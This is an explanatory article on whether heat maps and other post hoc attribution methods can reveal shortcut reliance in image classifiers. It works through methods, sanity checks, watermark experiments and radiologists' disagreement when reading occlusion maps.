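# Can heat maps and other after-the-fact explanations reliably reveal a model's weaknesses when experts read them differently?

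## What explanation-based debugging is and where judgement enters it

Explanation-based debugging is a way of looking for faults in a trained machine-learning model. An engineer or a domain expert picks one of the model's decisions, runs an algorithm called an attribution method to estimate which parts of the input the decision depended on, and judges whether the model relied on the right thing. The output is usually a heat map (or saliency map), a picture that colours each part of the input by its estimated importance. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heat maps as the most prevalent way of marking the image regions that matter. The person who interprets the explanation is the reader, and a reading is that person's conclusion about what the model relied on. Two readers can have different readings of the same map.

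Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a neural network for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs shortly before a hospital deploys it. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag, a text label on the image. Such reliance can arise when institutions differ both in how their images look and in how common the disease is, as *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-ray models, notes. If the hospital behind one tag sees mostly arthritic knees, the tag predicts arthritis, and the network learns to use it. Test images from the same hospitals carry the same tags, so the network scores well in testing but would fail at a hospital with a different tag or none.

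The hypothetical engineer's problem also occurs in practice. Medical Independent (2025) reported on a Dartmouth Health study in which researchers trained networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid refried beans or beer. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Knee X-rays do not show what a patient eats or drinks, and the researchers were concerned about confounding variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment.

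A model weakness is a systematic way in which a model fails, or succeeds for a reason that will not hold in use. The tag is a shortcut (or spurious feature), meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) call such faults "right for the wrong reasons" bugs, and point out that common performance metrics miss them when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Corrupting a model's weights causes wrong predictions that lower the test score, but a shortcut leaves the score high, which is why people turn to explanations to find it.

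These explanations are a posteriori, or post hoc, meaning that they are computed after training and don't change how the model decides. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) contrasts them with models that people can interpret directly. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on. A faithful map of the knee network highlights the tag, because the network's output depends on it. A map that highlighted the joint instead would reassure a radiologist but misreport how the network decides.

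### How the main methods work

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. Plotting the drops in probability by position gives the heat map. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and with a ball still in view, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

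Suppose the knee network gives a radiograph a score of 0.90 for arthritis. Covering patch A lowers the score to 0.30, and covering patch B lowers it to 0.85. The importance of a patch is the drop it causes, so A gets 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and B gets 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Patch A appears bright on the map and patch B nearly dark. These values can mislead. If the tag appeared twice on the image, covering either copy alone might change nothing, and both would get an importance near zero. The covered image may also look like nothing in the training data, so that the score drops simply because the input is strange. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this problem about altering pixels in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

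Gradient methods work without covering any part of the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image, which gives how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) objects that such sensitivities show how to alter an input to move it towards or away from a class, but not which parts put it in the class to begin with, which is usually what the reader wants to know. Gradients also vanish where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for a score that depends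 only on x.

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by adding up gradients along the way. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", often a black image, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input x. The importance of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the importances always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice the method takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The baseline matters more than it may seem. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the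 image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets no importance however much the model uses it, which is awkward for radiographs.

Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of feature channels, each responding to some learned pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get that channel's weight, sums the weighted channels, keeps only the positive part and stretches the result over the original image. The map is smooth and easy to look at, but it is coarse enough that a small tag next to a bone may end up in the same blob as the bone.

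Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs, in the simplest version in proportion to what each contributed. For example, a unit with relevance 0.8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 passes back 0.6 and 0.2. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that this process yields relevance values for every intermediate unit as well as for the pixels. The heat map depends on the method used. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) compared Grad-CAM and relevance propagation on the same image classifier, and relevance propagation spread the influence widely across the photograph while Grad-CAM kept more to the foreground.

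TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests a concept that the user supplies, such as hospital tags, instead of producing a heat map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) feed a network a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images, record the activations in one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. For each image of the class under study, they then check whether a small step in that direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it does, so 80 out of 100 arthritis images gives 0.8. Because any random set of images also produces a direction, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly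 from 0.5. The result covers a whole class at once, but users can test only the concepts they think of.

Influence functions rank training examples by how much the model's loss on a given test image would change if each example counted slightly more or less. They estimate this change without retraining the model. Idahl and colleagues describe an experiment by Koh and Liang, who flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and showed that influence scores help to find them. With the knee network, the top-ranked examples for a tagged radiograph might be other tagged radiographs, but the reader would still have to notice what they have in common.

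### Three questions in one glance

Patch A's importance of 0.60 shows that the output is sensitive to that patch. If the patch contains the tag, the edge of a bone and some bright background, the grey square removed all three at once, so the map cannot show which one the network used, or whether the lettering, the brightness or the position mattered. The score also doesn't show a fault, because the same 0.60 on a narrowed joint space would be a good sign.

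A faithful map shows only which region the model relied on, so a reader who concludes from it that "the model is cheating" has also decided what the model used in that region and whether using it is wrong.

Achtibat and colleagues give an example of how the same highlighted region can reflect different features. Their heat maps for an age classifier highlighted the eye region in three faces, which the network had placed in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. Their own method, which splits a map up by the network's internal features, suggested that the network had used large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible white of the eye in the younger adult, and wrinkles in the oldest face. With only the plain heat maps, readers would have had to guess these features. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) adds that some general attributes of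 an image have no location, so no set of pixels can represent them, and suggests that saliency maps may lead people to give such attributes too little weight.

This matters in medicine because a heat map can highlight the right region while the network relies on the wrong property of it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. They explained the decisions with SHAP, a method that hides groups of pixels in many combinations and divides the resulting changes in output among them. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where a clinician would also look, so the maps alone would have given a clinician no reason to doubt the networks. But clinicians judge the size of the cup inside the disc relative to the disc, and disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues varied the apparent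 size of the disc, the networks' outputs shifted with it.

Whether a model is wrong to use a feature depends on the task, so even a perfect heat map cannot settle it. Adebayo and colleagues state that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. The same study by Sourget and colleagues gives a clear example, a chest X-ray network that used pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. The two can occur together, but the pacemaker does not cause the condition. A reader has to know that, and an engineer without medical training might well consider the pacemaker a sensible clue. Outside medicine, the answer can depend on what the model is for. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. The leaf is reasonable evidence if the model is meant to identify butterflies in meadows, but it does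 not help with museum specimens.

### From map to repair

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Compute an explanation, having chosen the method, its settings and the inputs to explain.
2. Read it, and form a view of what the model relied on.
3. Suspect something specific enough to be false, such as "the network raises its arthritis score when it sees this hospital's tag".
4. Test the suspicion with an intervention: change the feature, or a part of the model, and measure whether the output changes.
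5. Repair the model by changing the data, the training objective or the weights.
6. Verify that the weakness is gone and that the model still does its job, preferably on data from somewhere else.

Explanation-based debugging goes beyond looking at heat maps by testing suspected flaws with interventions. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a test of the suspicion that its models used laterality markers, which show left and right on a radiograph. Researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The marker more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Repairs can be simple too. Physics World quotes researchers who covered the labels on bone radiographs, after which their network performed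 significantly better and its attention moved towards the bones.

Reading a map and suspecting a weakness take the most judgement. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes subjective interpretation as a major limitation of visualisation methods, and adds that the people inspecting the results are typically those who developed the method. Choosing a method also takes some judgement, before anyone has looked at a map. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and they concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

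The procedure can go wrong because the map misreports the model or because the reader misreads the map. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, make a similar distinction between system-specific and user-specific failures and complain that researchers mostly study them separately. The two failures need different remedies. If the map leaves out a tag that the network uses, no radiologist can find it by reading the map, and the engineer needs a better explanation method or a check on the current one. If the map shows the tag but the radiologist dismisses it as clutter, a better algorithm will not help, and the work has to go into how people read the map. Measuring that kind of failure requires either several experts who read the same map or readers who examine a model with a planted fault, so that the right answer is known.

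The two failures can look identical, since both end in a missed weakness or a false alarm. Bove and colleagues argue for assessing faithfulness before anything else, partly because developers can do that without involving users. It also makes sense to start there because a disagreement between two readers is hard to interpret while the map itself is in doubt, since both may be wrong about the model.

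## Checking that a heat map reflects the model before anyone reads it

Agreement between readers can be just as uninformative. Suppose ten radiologists look at a knee radiograph through a filter that brightens every sharp edge. All ten would report that the bone contours stand out, and their measured agreement would be close to perfect. But the filter does not use the network, so they would give the same reading whether the network relied on the joint, relied on the hospital tag or had never been trained. Their agreement would be evidence about the network only if a different network would have produced a different map, and an engineer can check that before any radiologist is involved.

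### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known check of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It goes as follows:

1. Compute the heat map for one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until no learned weight is left.
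4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for instance by ranking the pixels by importance in both maps and correlating the ranks.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about knees, so if its map still looks like the original, the original didn't depend on what the trained network had learned. In a companion test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. That network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

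Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but drops negative values at every layer, failed because its maps barely changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Its maps look crisp and convincing, but they resemble the output of an edge detector. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) then tested a larger group of methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing values backwards, including variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. Every method except DeepLIFT produced maps that were insensitive to the weights of the later layers.

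Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to develop relevance propagation, objected to using the check to rank methods. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, points out that meaningless noise scores very well, because one noisy map rarely resembles another. It also argues that channels that respond strongly in the lower layers will probably still contribute strongly after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. Both points seem right. A map that stays the same after complete randomisation is useless for debugging, but a change is very weak evidence that a map is good.

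### A watermark on cats and dogs

Randomisation destroys everything the network learned, but engineers more often have a network that does its task well and want to know whether it relies on a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heat maps can distinguish networks that rely on a shortcut from those that don't. They modelled the set-up on a well-known case in which relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a horse classifier.

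They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry a translucent logo, so the watermark is a shortcut. In the balanced version, half of each class carries it, and it gives no information about the class. The third version has no watermarks. On each version they trained small convolutional networks, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and then measured the AUC of every group on all three kinds of test data:

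| Networks trained on | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark was associated with dogs and worst on balanced data, where it misled them on half of the cats. The networks in the middle row had seen just as many watermarks but were not misled. An engineer would want heat maps that distinguish these two groups.

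Clark and colleagues then took test images with and without the watermark and computed maps with five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ). For each map, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark area by the average across the whole image. A ratio of 1 means pixels in that area received average importance, and a ratio of 2 means they received twice the average.

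With Integrated Gradients, the ratio on watermarked cats was 1.89 for the confounded networks, 1.72 for the balanced networks and 2.44 for networks trained without watermarks. On the same photographs without the watermark, all three groups had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use any network, gave the watermark a ratio of 1.79. A reader who saw only the maps would suspect all three groups of relying on the watermark, especially the networks trained without it.

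Clark and colleagues express this as R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. When only the confounded and balanced networks were compared, whether training had made the watermark a shortcut or irrelevant explained 2% or 3%. Across all three groups, training explained between 8% and 31%, so the maps did depend on the networks to some extent, but mostly because the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it extra importance. The difference between confounded and balanced networks was statistically significant for every method but far too small to see in a single map.

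Even a good method should produce a high value like the 45%, because its map of a network that uses the watermark should change when the watermark disappears. The case against the maps therefore depends on the 2–3%.

A second experiment, on animals and vehicles, replaced the watermark with the brightness of the whole picture. In the confounded version, half of the animal images were darker than normal and half of the vehicle images were brighter. The AUC of networks trained on it fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a much steeper drop than with the watermark. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter test images and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to lightness changes only in the confounded networks, as a useful method should, although it had done no better than the others with the watermark.

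Clark and colleagues conclude that the importance assigned to parts of a test image mainly depends on how much they stand out. They also suggest re-examining earlier successes, because a brain lesion in a scan or a cancer cell on a slide often stands out, so a method that only highlights what stands out would appear to have found the right evidence.

### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of each importance value and averaged over the red, green and blue channels, which could have hidden a real difference between the networks. Suppose a watermark covers four pixels. In a confounded network, each pixel might push the score towards "dog" by 0.2, giving a signed total of 0.8. In a balanced network, two pixels might push towards "dog" by 0.2 and two away from it by 0.2, giving a total of 0. Without signs, both watermarks average 0.2 per pixel. The signed maps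 in the experiment may not show this pattern. Discarding signs also removes the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which holds only for signed values. However, an ordinary heat map shows the strength of an effect but not its direction, so the unsigned ratio is probably close to what readers see.

The other feature is the baseline. Clark and colleagues recoded the same photographs so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, which left the pictures themselves unchanged, and trained new networks that performed as well as the old ones. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more.

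The formula for Integrated Gradients explains part of this. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.9 and the score rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness. With a baseline of 0, which means black, its importance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After recoding, the same pixel has the value 0.1, the score falls by 0.5 per unit, and a baseline of 0 now means white, so the importance is −0.05. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the pixel with black and the second with white. The "importance" of a bright watermark therefore depends partly on a default setting. Clark and colleagues kept the default settings on purpose, and point out that tuning a method requires knowing the right answer, which nobody has when debugging an unfamiliar model. This makes it hard to defend the method by saying that users should choose the baseline with care.

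A good model may use features that aren't statistically associated with the label, although Clark and colleagues hold that only associated features should count as important. Suppose a patch of fur has a brightness of 0.5 and the watermark adds 0.3, giving 0.8 in the image. If a nearby background pixel contains only the added 0.3, the model can subtract it to recover 0.5. The output then depends on the background pixel, so a faithful map should highlight it, even though the pixel carries no information about cats or dogs. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

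The balanced networks may have used the watermark in this way. The drop from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data suggests that the watermark disturbed even the networks that never saw one in training. So the experiment doesn't establish that the maps were unfaithful. Testing that would require comparing each map with how much that network's score changes when the watermark appears. For debugging, it matters more that readers could not have used the maps to tell a shortcut from a harmless use of the same feature. The experiment does establish this, for one small architecture and five methods at their default settings.

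A small textbook experiment had the opposite result. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained one network to distinguish cats from automobiles, using 300 tiny photographs of each, and a second network on the same photographs with a white 5 × 5 square added to the top-left corner of every automobile. The second network was 98% accurate on test images with the square and 63% accurate on images without it, while the first hardly changed (83.5% and 86.5%). Birchfield then made heat maps for images with the square, using plain gradients and Grad-CAM, and counted how often the brightest point fell inside the square. For the first network, it never did with either method. For the second, it did in 96% of the gradient maps and in every Grad-CAM map.

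The two results conflict most sharply over networks that had never seen the mark in training. In Birchfield's experiment such a network ignored it, and in the watermark study such networks gave it the most importance of all. Several differences could be responsible:

- **Strength of the shortcut.** The square appeared on every automobile and on no cat, while the watermark was only an 80/20 clue, and the confounded networks still managed an AUC of 0.86 without it.
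- **Method.** Neither plain gradients nor Grad-CAM was among the five methods in the watermark study, and neither multiplies by the brightness of the pixel.
- **Measure.** Birchfield located the single brightest point. An average over a large watermark could rise a good deal without containing the peak.
- **Comparison.** Birchfield had no balanced network, so the experiment can't show whether the maps would have cleared a network that had met the square and learned that it meant nothing.

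The textbook result deserves little weight on its own. The book reports no repeated runs for it and, according to the preface, was distilled by an AI model from AI-written course notes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the watermark result holds for every method. An obvious next experiment would be to run Grad-CAM on balanced and confounded networks like those of Clark and colleagues.

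*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence in favour of attribution, from digital pathology. Two of the team, Müller and Klauschen, had helped to develop relevance propagation, though the paper was not a reply to the watermark study. Its models divide a huge image of a tissue slide into thousands of patches and combine them into one prediction. To check a heat map, the researchers remove patches from most to least important according to the map, recomputing the prediction as they go, then repeat the process in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so they score the map by the area between the two prediction curves.

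A comparison of six explanation methods on ten datasets found that relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and a simple method that feeds the model one patch at a time did consistently better than the rest. Attention maps, the most common choice in the field, were unfaithful in almost all cases, which is striking because they come directly from weights inside the model.

This is consistent with the watermark study. The maps here assign importance to whole patches that another network has already turned into lists of features, so pixel brightness plays no direct part. And removal tests measure what the output depends on, including suppressors. Clark and colleagues reject such tests as evidence that a method can find shortcuts, because the tests score maps higher for highlighting suppressors. A method can pass the patch test even if a reader can't use its maps to tell whether the model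 relies on a shortcut.

### Several maps of one decision

Two methods run on the same image often produce quite different maps. Somani and Prasad compared methods on a single image classifier in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*. The maps from Grad-CAM and from LIME, which hides regions of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, often had an overlap below 0.4 on a standard set of photographs. Overlap is the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one marks.

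Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, found even less agreement between methods when they explained a network that identifies wood species under the microscope about as well as human experts. They correlated the maps pixel by pixel, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.17 across all pairs of methods, and 0.10 for a second network that recognised fertiliser treatments in aerial photographs of wheat and rye. On the wood images, even the correlation between Grad-CAM and its close relative ScoreCAM was only just above 0.4.

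Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. But the reader still has to choose a map. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that practitioners often use ad hoc rules when methods conflict.

Choosing the heat map that makes most sense is a tempting but very poor way to find a model's weaknesses, because it filters out the evidence of them. Suppose an engineer computes six maps for the knee network, and five highlight the joint while one highlights the hospital tag. A radiologist asked which is best will choose one of the five. But a faithful map of a faulty model should look wrong, because the model is relying on the wrong thing. Choosing by plausibility also moves the subjective judgement to an earlier step, where nobody records it. Readers may later agree perfectly about a map that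 somebody chose because it matched expectations.

Written annotations by experts only partly help. Nieradzik and colleagues asked wood anatomists to mark the features they consider decisive, then compared the maps with these marks. No method matched well. Plain gradients had the highest correlation, at under 0.3, but Grad-CAM ranked first on a different measure of similarity. Nieradzik and colleagues also acknowledge that the network may use different features than the anatomists do, in which case a faithful map should not match the marks.

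Combining maps doesn't remove the problem either. Somani and Prasad merged several methods, weighting each by its confidence and its agreement with the others. On two of the three datasets they tabulate, the merged map covered the objects in the photographs better than any single map did. That suits their purpose, which is to outline objects. In debugging, though, a merged map can cover the object better because it has averaged out the one map that marked a background shortcut. Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability and not of truth, which seems right. In the watermark study, all five methods highlighted the watermark in every group of networks, so their agreement didn't help identify which group had learned the shortcut.

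### Whether post hoc explanation can work at all

Some researchers think these failures show that explaining a model after the fact is the wrong approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be the model itself, and just as hard to understand. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin recommends building models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems.

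A second argument starts from what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that radiographs from the training hospitals have a tag exactly when the joint is narrowed. Model A bases its score on the narrowing, model B on the tag, and model C on half of each. All three give identical scores to every image in the data, yet a faithful map would highlight the joint for A, the tag for B and both for C. So an explanation of one model is not a finding about arthritis, and it may not even hold after retraining, because the same procedure with a different random start could produce B instead of A. Rudin argues that if so many models do equally well, some are probably simple enough to understand, and one should look for those.

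The example also supports the other side, because no accuracy score on that data can distinguish A from B. Someone who already has one of these models and can't replace it needs another way to find out which it is.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) doubt that built-in interpretability has delivered what it promises. Companies mostly use ready-made networks and lack the expertise to design their own, and many "interpretable" designs are only partly interpretable. For example, an attention layer's weights show how much each intermediate value counts in the weighted sum it computes. But earlier layers have already mixed the input words together, so a large weight on the third value need not mean that the third word mattered. The poor results of attention maps in pathology fit this criticism.

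The case for interpretable models has since become stronger. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs that routes its predictions through a layer of concepts with human-readable names. The model also learns during training what a missing input looks like, which avoids occlusion's problem of producing inputs unlike anything the model has seen. They report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are a company's claims about its own product, and they concern text, but they weaken the assumption that interpretability must greatly reduce performance.

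*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) is probably the fullest philosophical reply to Rudin. Oh accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations and cites a proof that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. But Oh argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, provided they know where the simplification fails and test what follows from it. Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which networks classified images of pancreatic tissue. The explanations highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances, controlled for age, sex and body mass index, and found that the islets of diabetic patients lay closer to fat cells.

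The example works because the final test didn't involve the network, so the distances would have been the same even if the heat map had misreported what the network used. In debugging, the network is what is being studied, so this defence applies only if someone tests the suspicion by intervening on the network. Then even a mediocre map can be worth having, since a wrong suspicion wastes only an afternoon. But a test only guards against wrong suspicions. If the map leaves out the tag, nobody will think to test for it. Rudin's objection is strongest in this case, because people would like to cite a clean-looking map before a hospital deploys the network.

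### What to run before the readers see anything

The following checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Each allows only a limited conclusion.

| Check | If it goes badly | If it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the map with an edge filter and with the brightness of the image | A close match means that readers should draw no conclusions from highlighted edges or bright areas | The picture alone does not account for the map |
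| Randomise the network's weights | If the map survives, drop the method for this network | The map depends on the learned weights in some way, though noise would pass too |
| Replace a black baseline with a white or blurred one | If a region's importance vanishes, report it only relative to the baseline | The importance does not hinge on the region's brightness |
| Remove regions in order of importance, and again in random order | If the order makes no difference, the map does not show what the output depends on | The output depends on the highlighted regions, possibly as suppressors |
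| Train a second network on data in which the suspected feature is balanced | If the maps look alike, readers cannot use them to identify this shortcut | Readers can use the maps to look for this kind of shortcut |

The removal check is complicated on ordinary photographs because something has to replace the removed pixels. Nieradzik and colleagues show that a related test, which adds pixels back, most important first, gives different results depending on whether it starts from a black image or a blurred one. It is worth running both versions and trusting a ranking of methods only if it holds in both.

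An engineer can balance the data only after suspecting a particular shortcut. Without a suspicion, the engineer can plant a mark in the images, as Birchfield did, and see whether the maps reveal it. The mark should be about as faint and as loosely tied to the label as a real shortcut would be, because a bright square on every image of one class is the easiest case. The engineer should also compare the maps with those from a network trained on images with the same mark in both classes, and then use these results to settle the method, baseline and colour scale before any expert says which map looks right.

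## How far experts agree about the same heat map

Two experts may read the same map differently even if it passes these checks. Few researchers have measured how often that happens. The most direct attempt comes from lung cancer screening. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists the same occlusion maps and asked them to describe what the maps highlighted.

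### Thirty-six radiologists and twenty scans

The study used 20 low-dose chest CT scans, ten benign and ten malignant. An existing network had classified 15 of them correctly but had labeled three benign cases malignant and two malignant cases benign. The researchers computed an occlusion map for each scan by covering small cubes of the volume, then chose the slice where the map was brightest and zoomed in on the bright part.

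The radiologists, recruited at a conference, had an average of 11.5 years of experience. They drew rectangles around the highlighted areas and described each area in the words they would use in a report, producing 1,009 annotations. To match annotations of the same place, Gandomkar and colleagues grouped rectangles whose upper left corners lay within 50 pixels of each other, which gave 17 regions on the benign scans and 24 on the malignant ones. They also merged words with the same meaning, such as "small" and "tiny", and compared the main labels, such as "nodule" or "vessel".

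The radiologists agreed on the main label in 5 of the 41 regions, or 12%. Average agreement was much higher. On benign scans, it was 72% where the network was right and 66% where it was wrong. On malignant scans, it was 70% where the network was right and 50% where it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.36 and p = 0.16), but the network's errors contributed only three regions on benign scans and five on malignant ones, so the study was too small to confirm or rule out the drop from 70% to 50%. If real, that drop would matter a great deal, because engineers debugging a model spend much of their time on its errors.

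The paper counts five regions with almost perfect agreement but describes six. All six show normal anatomy: five vessels and an area of diaphragm or rib. This is mildly encouraging, because it is suspicious for a cancer network to rely on a rib, and these radiologists would at least have agreed that the region showed one.

In the three benign cases that the network called malignant, most annotations said "nodule", and the radiologists used several terms that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than in the benign cases that the network got right. Their descriptions would have given an engineer little reason to doubt the network. But the radiologists knew the network's classifications, which may have influenced their wording.

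### What counts as agreement

The 12% and roughly 70% figures come from the same annotations, so they must measure different things. The paper gives no numerical threshold for the 12%, but it refers to agreement "between all radiologists who annotated" a region, which sounds like unanimity or something very close to it. The averages of roughly 70% seem to be the share of readers who gave a region's most common label.

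Unanimity is a strict standard for a large group. If each reader independently chooses the majority label 95% of the time, the chance that all n readers choose it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three readers, 66% for eight and about 16% for 36. But not every radiologist described every region. The 1,009 annotations average about 25 per region, and 25 such readers would be unanimous 28% of the time. For that figure to fall to 12%, each reader would have to choose the majority label about 92% of the time, which most people would call good agreement.

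Agreement was not that good on average, and it was very uneven across regions. If 70% of readers chose the majority label in every region, 25 readers would be unanimous about once in 7,500 regions, but here they were unanimous in five of 41. So a few regions were obvious to everybody, and agreement on the other 36 must have averaged around 64%. For an engineer, this is more useful than the 12% of regions with unanimous agreement, because it means that on a typical contested region about one radiologist in three would have chosen a different label from the most common one.

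The same problem arises without AI. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Both figures describe the same diagnoses, so an agreement percentage means little without the number of readers and the rule for counting a case as agreed.

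### Correcting for chance

Percentages also ignore luck. If shortcuts are rare, two readers who answer "no shortcut" almost every time will agree on most maps without looking at them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two radiologists each judge the same 100 maps:

| | Second reader: shortcut | Second reader: no shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: shortcut | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First reader: no shortcut | 10 | 75 | 85 |
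| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 10 + 75 maps, so their raw agreement is 0.85. The first reader reports a shortcut on 15% of the maps and the second on 20%. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would report one on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the maps and neither would on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.71. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

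κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Artificial Intelligence Increases the Agreement among Physicians Classifying Focal Skeleton/Bone Marrow Uptake* gives the usual verbal scale, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". The counts in the table show the disagreement more plainly, as both readers saw a shortcut in only 10 of the 25 maps where at least one did.

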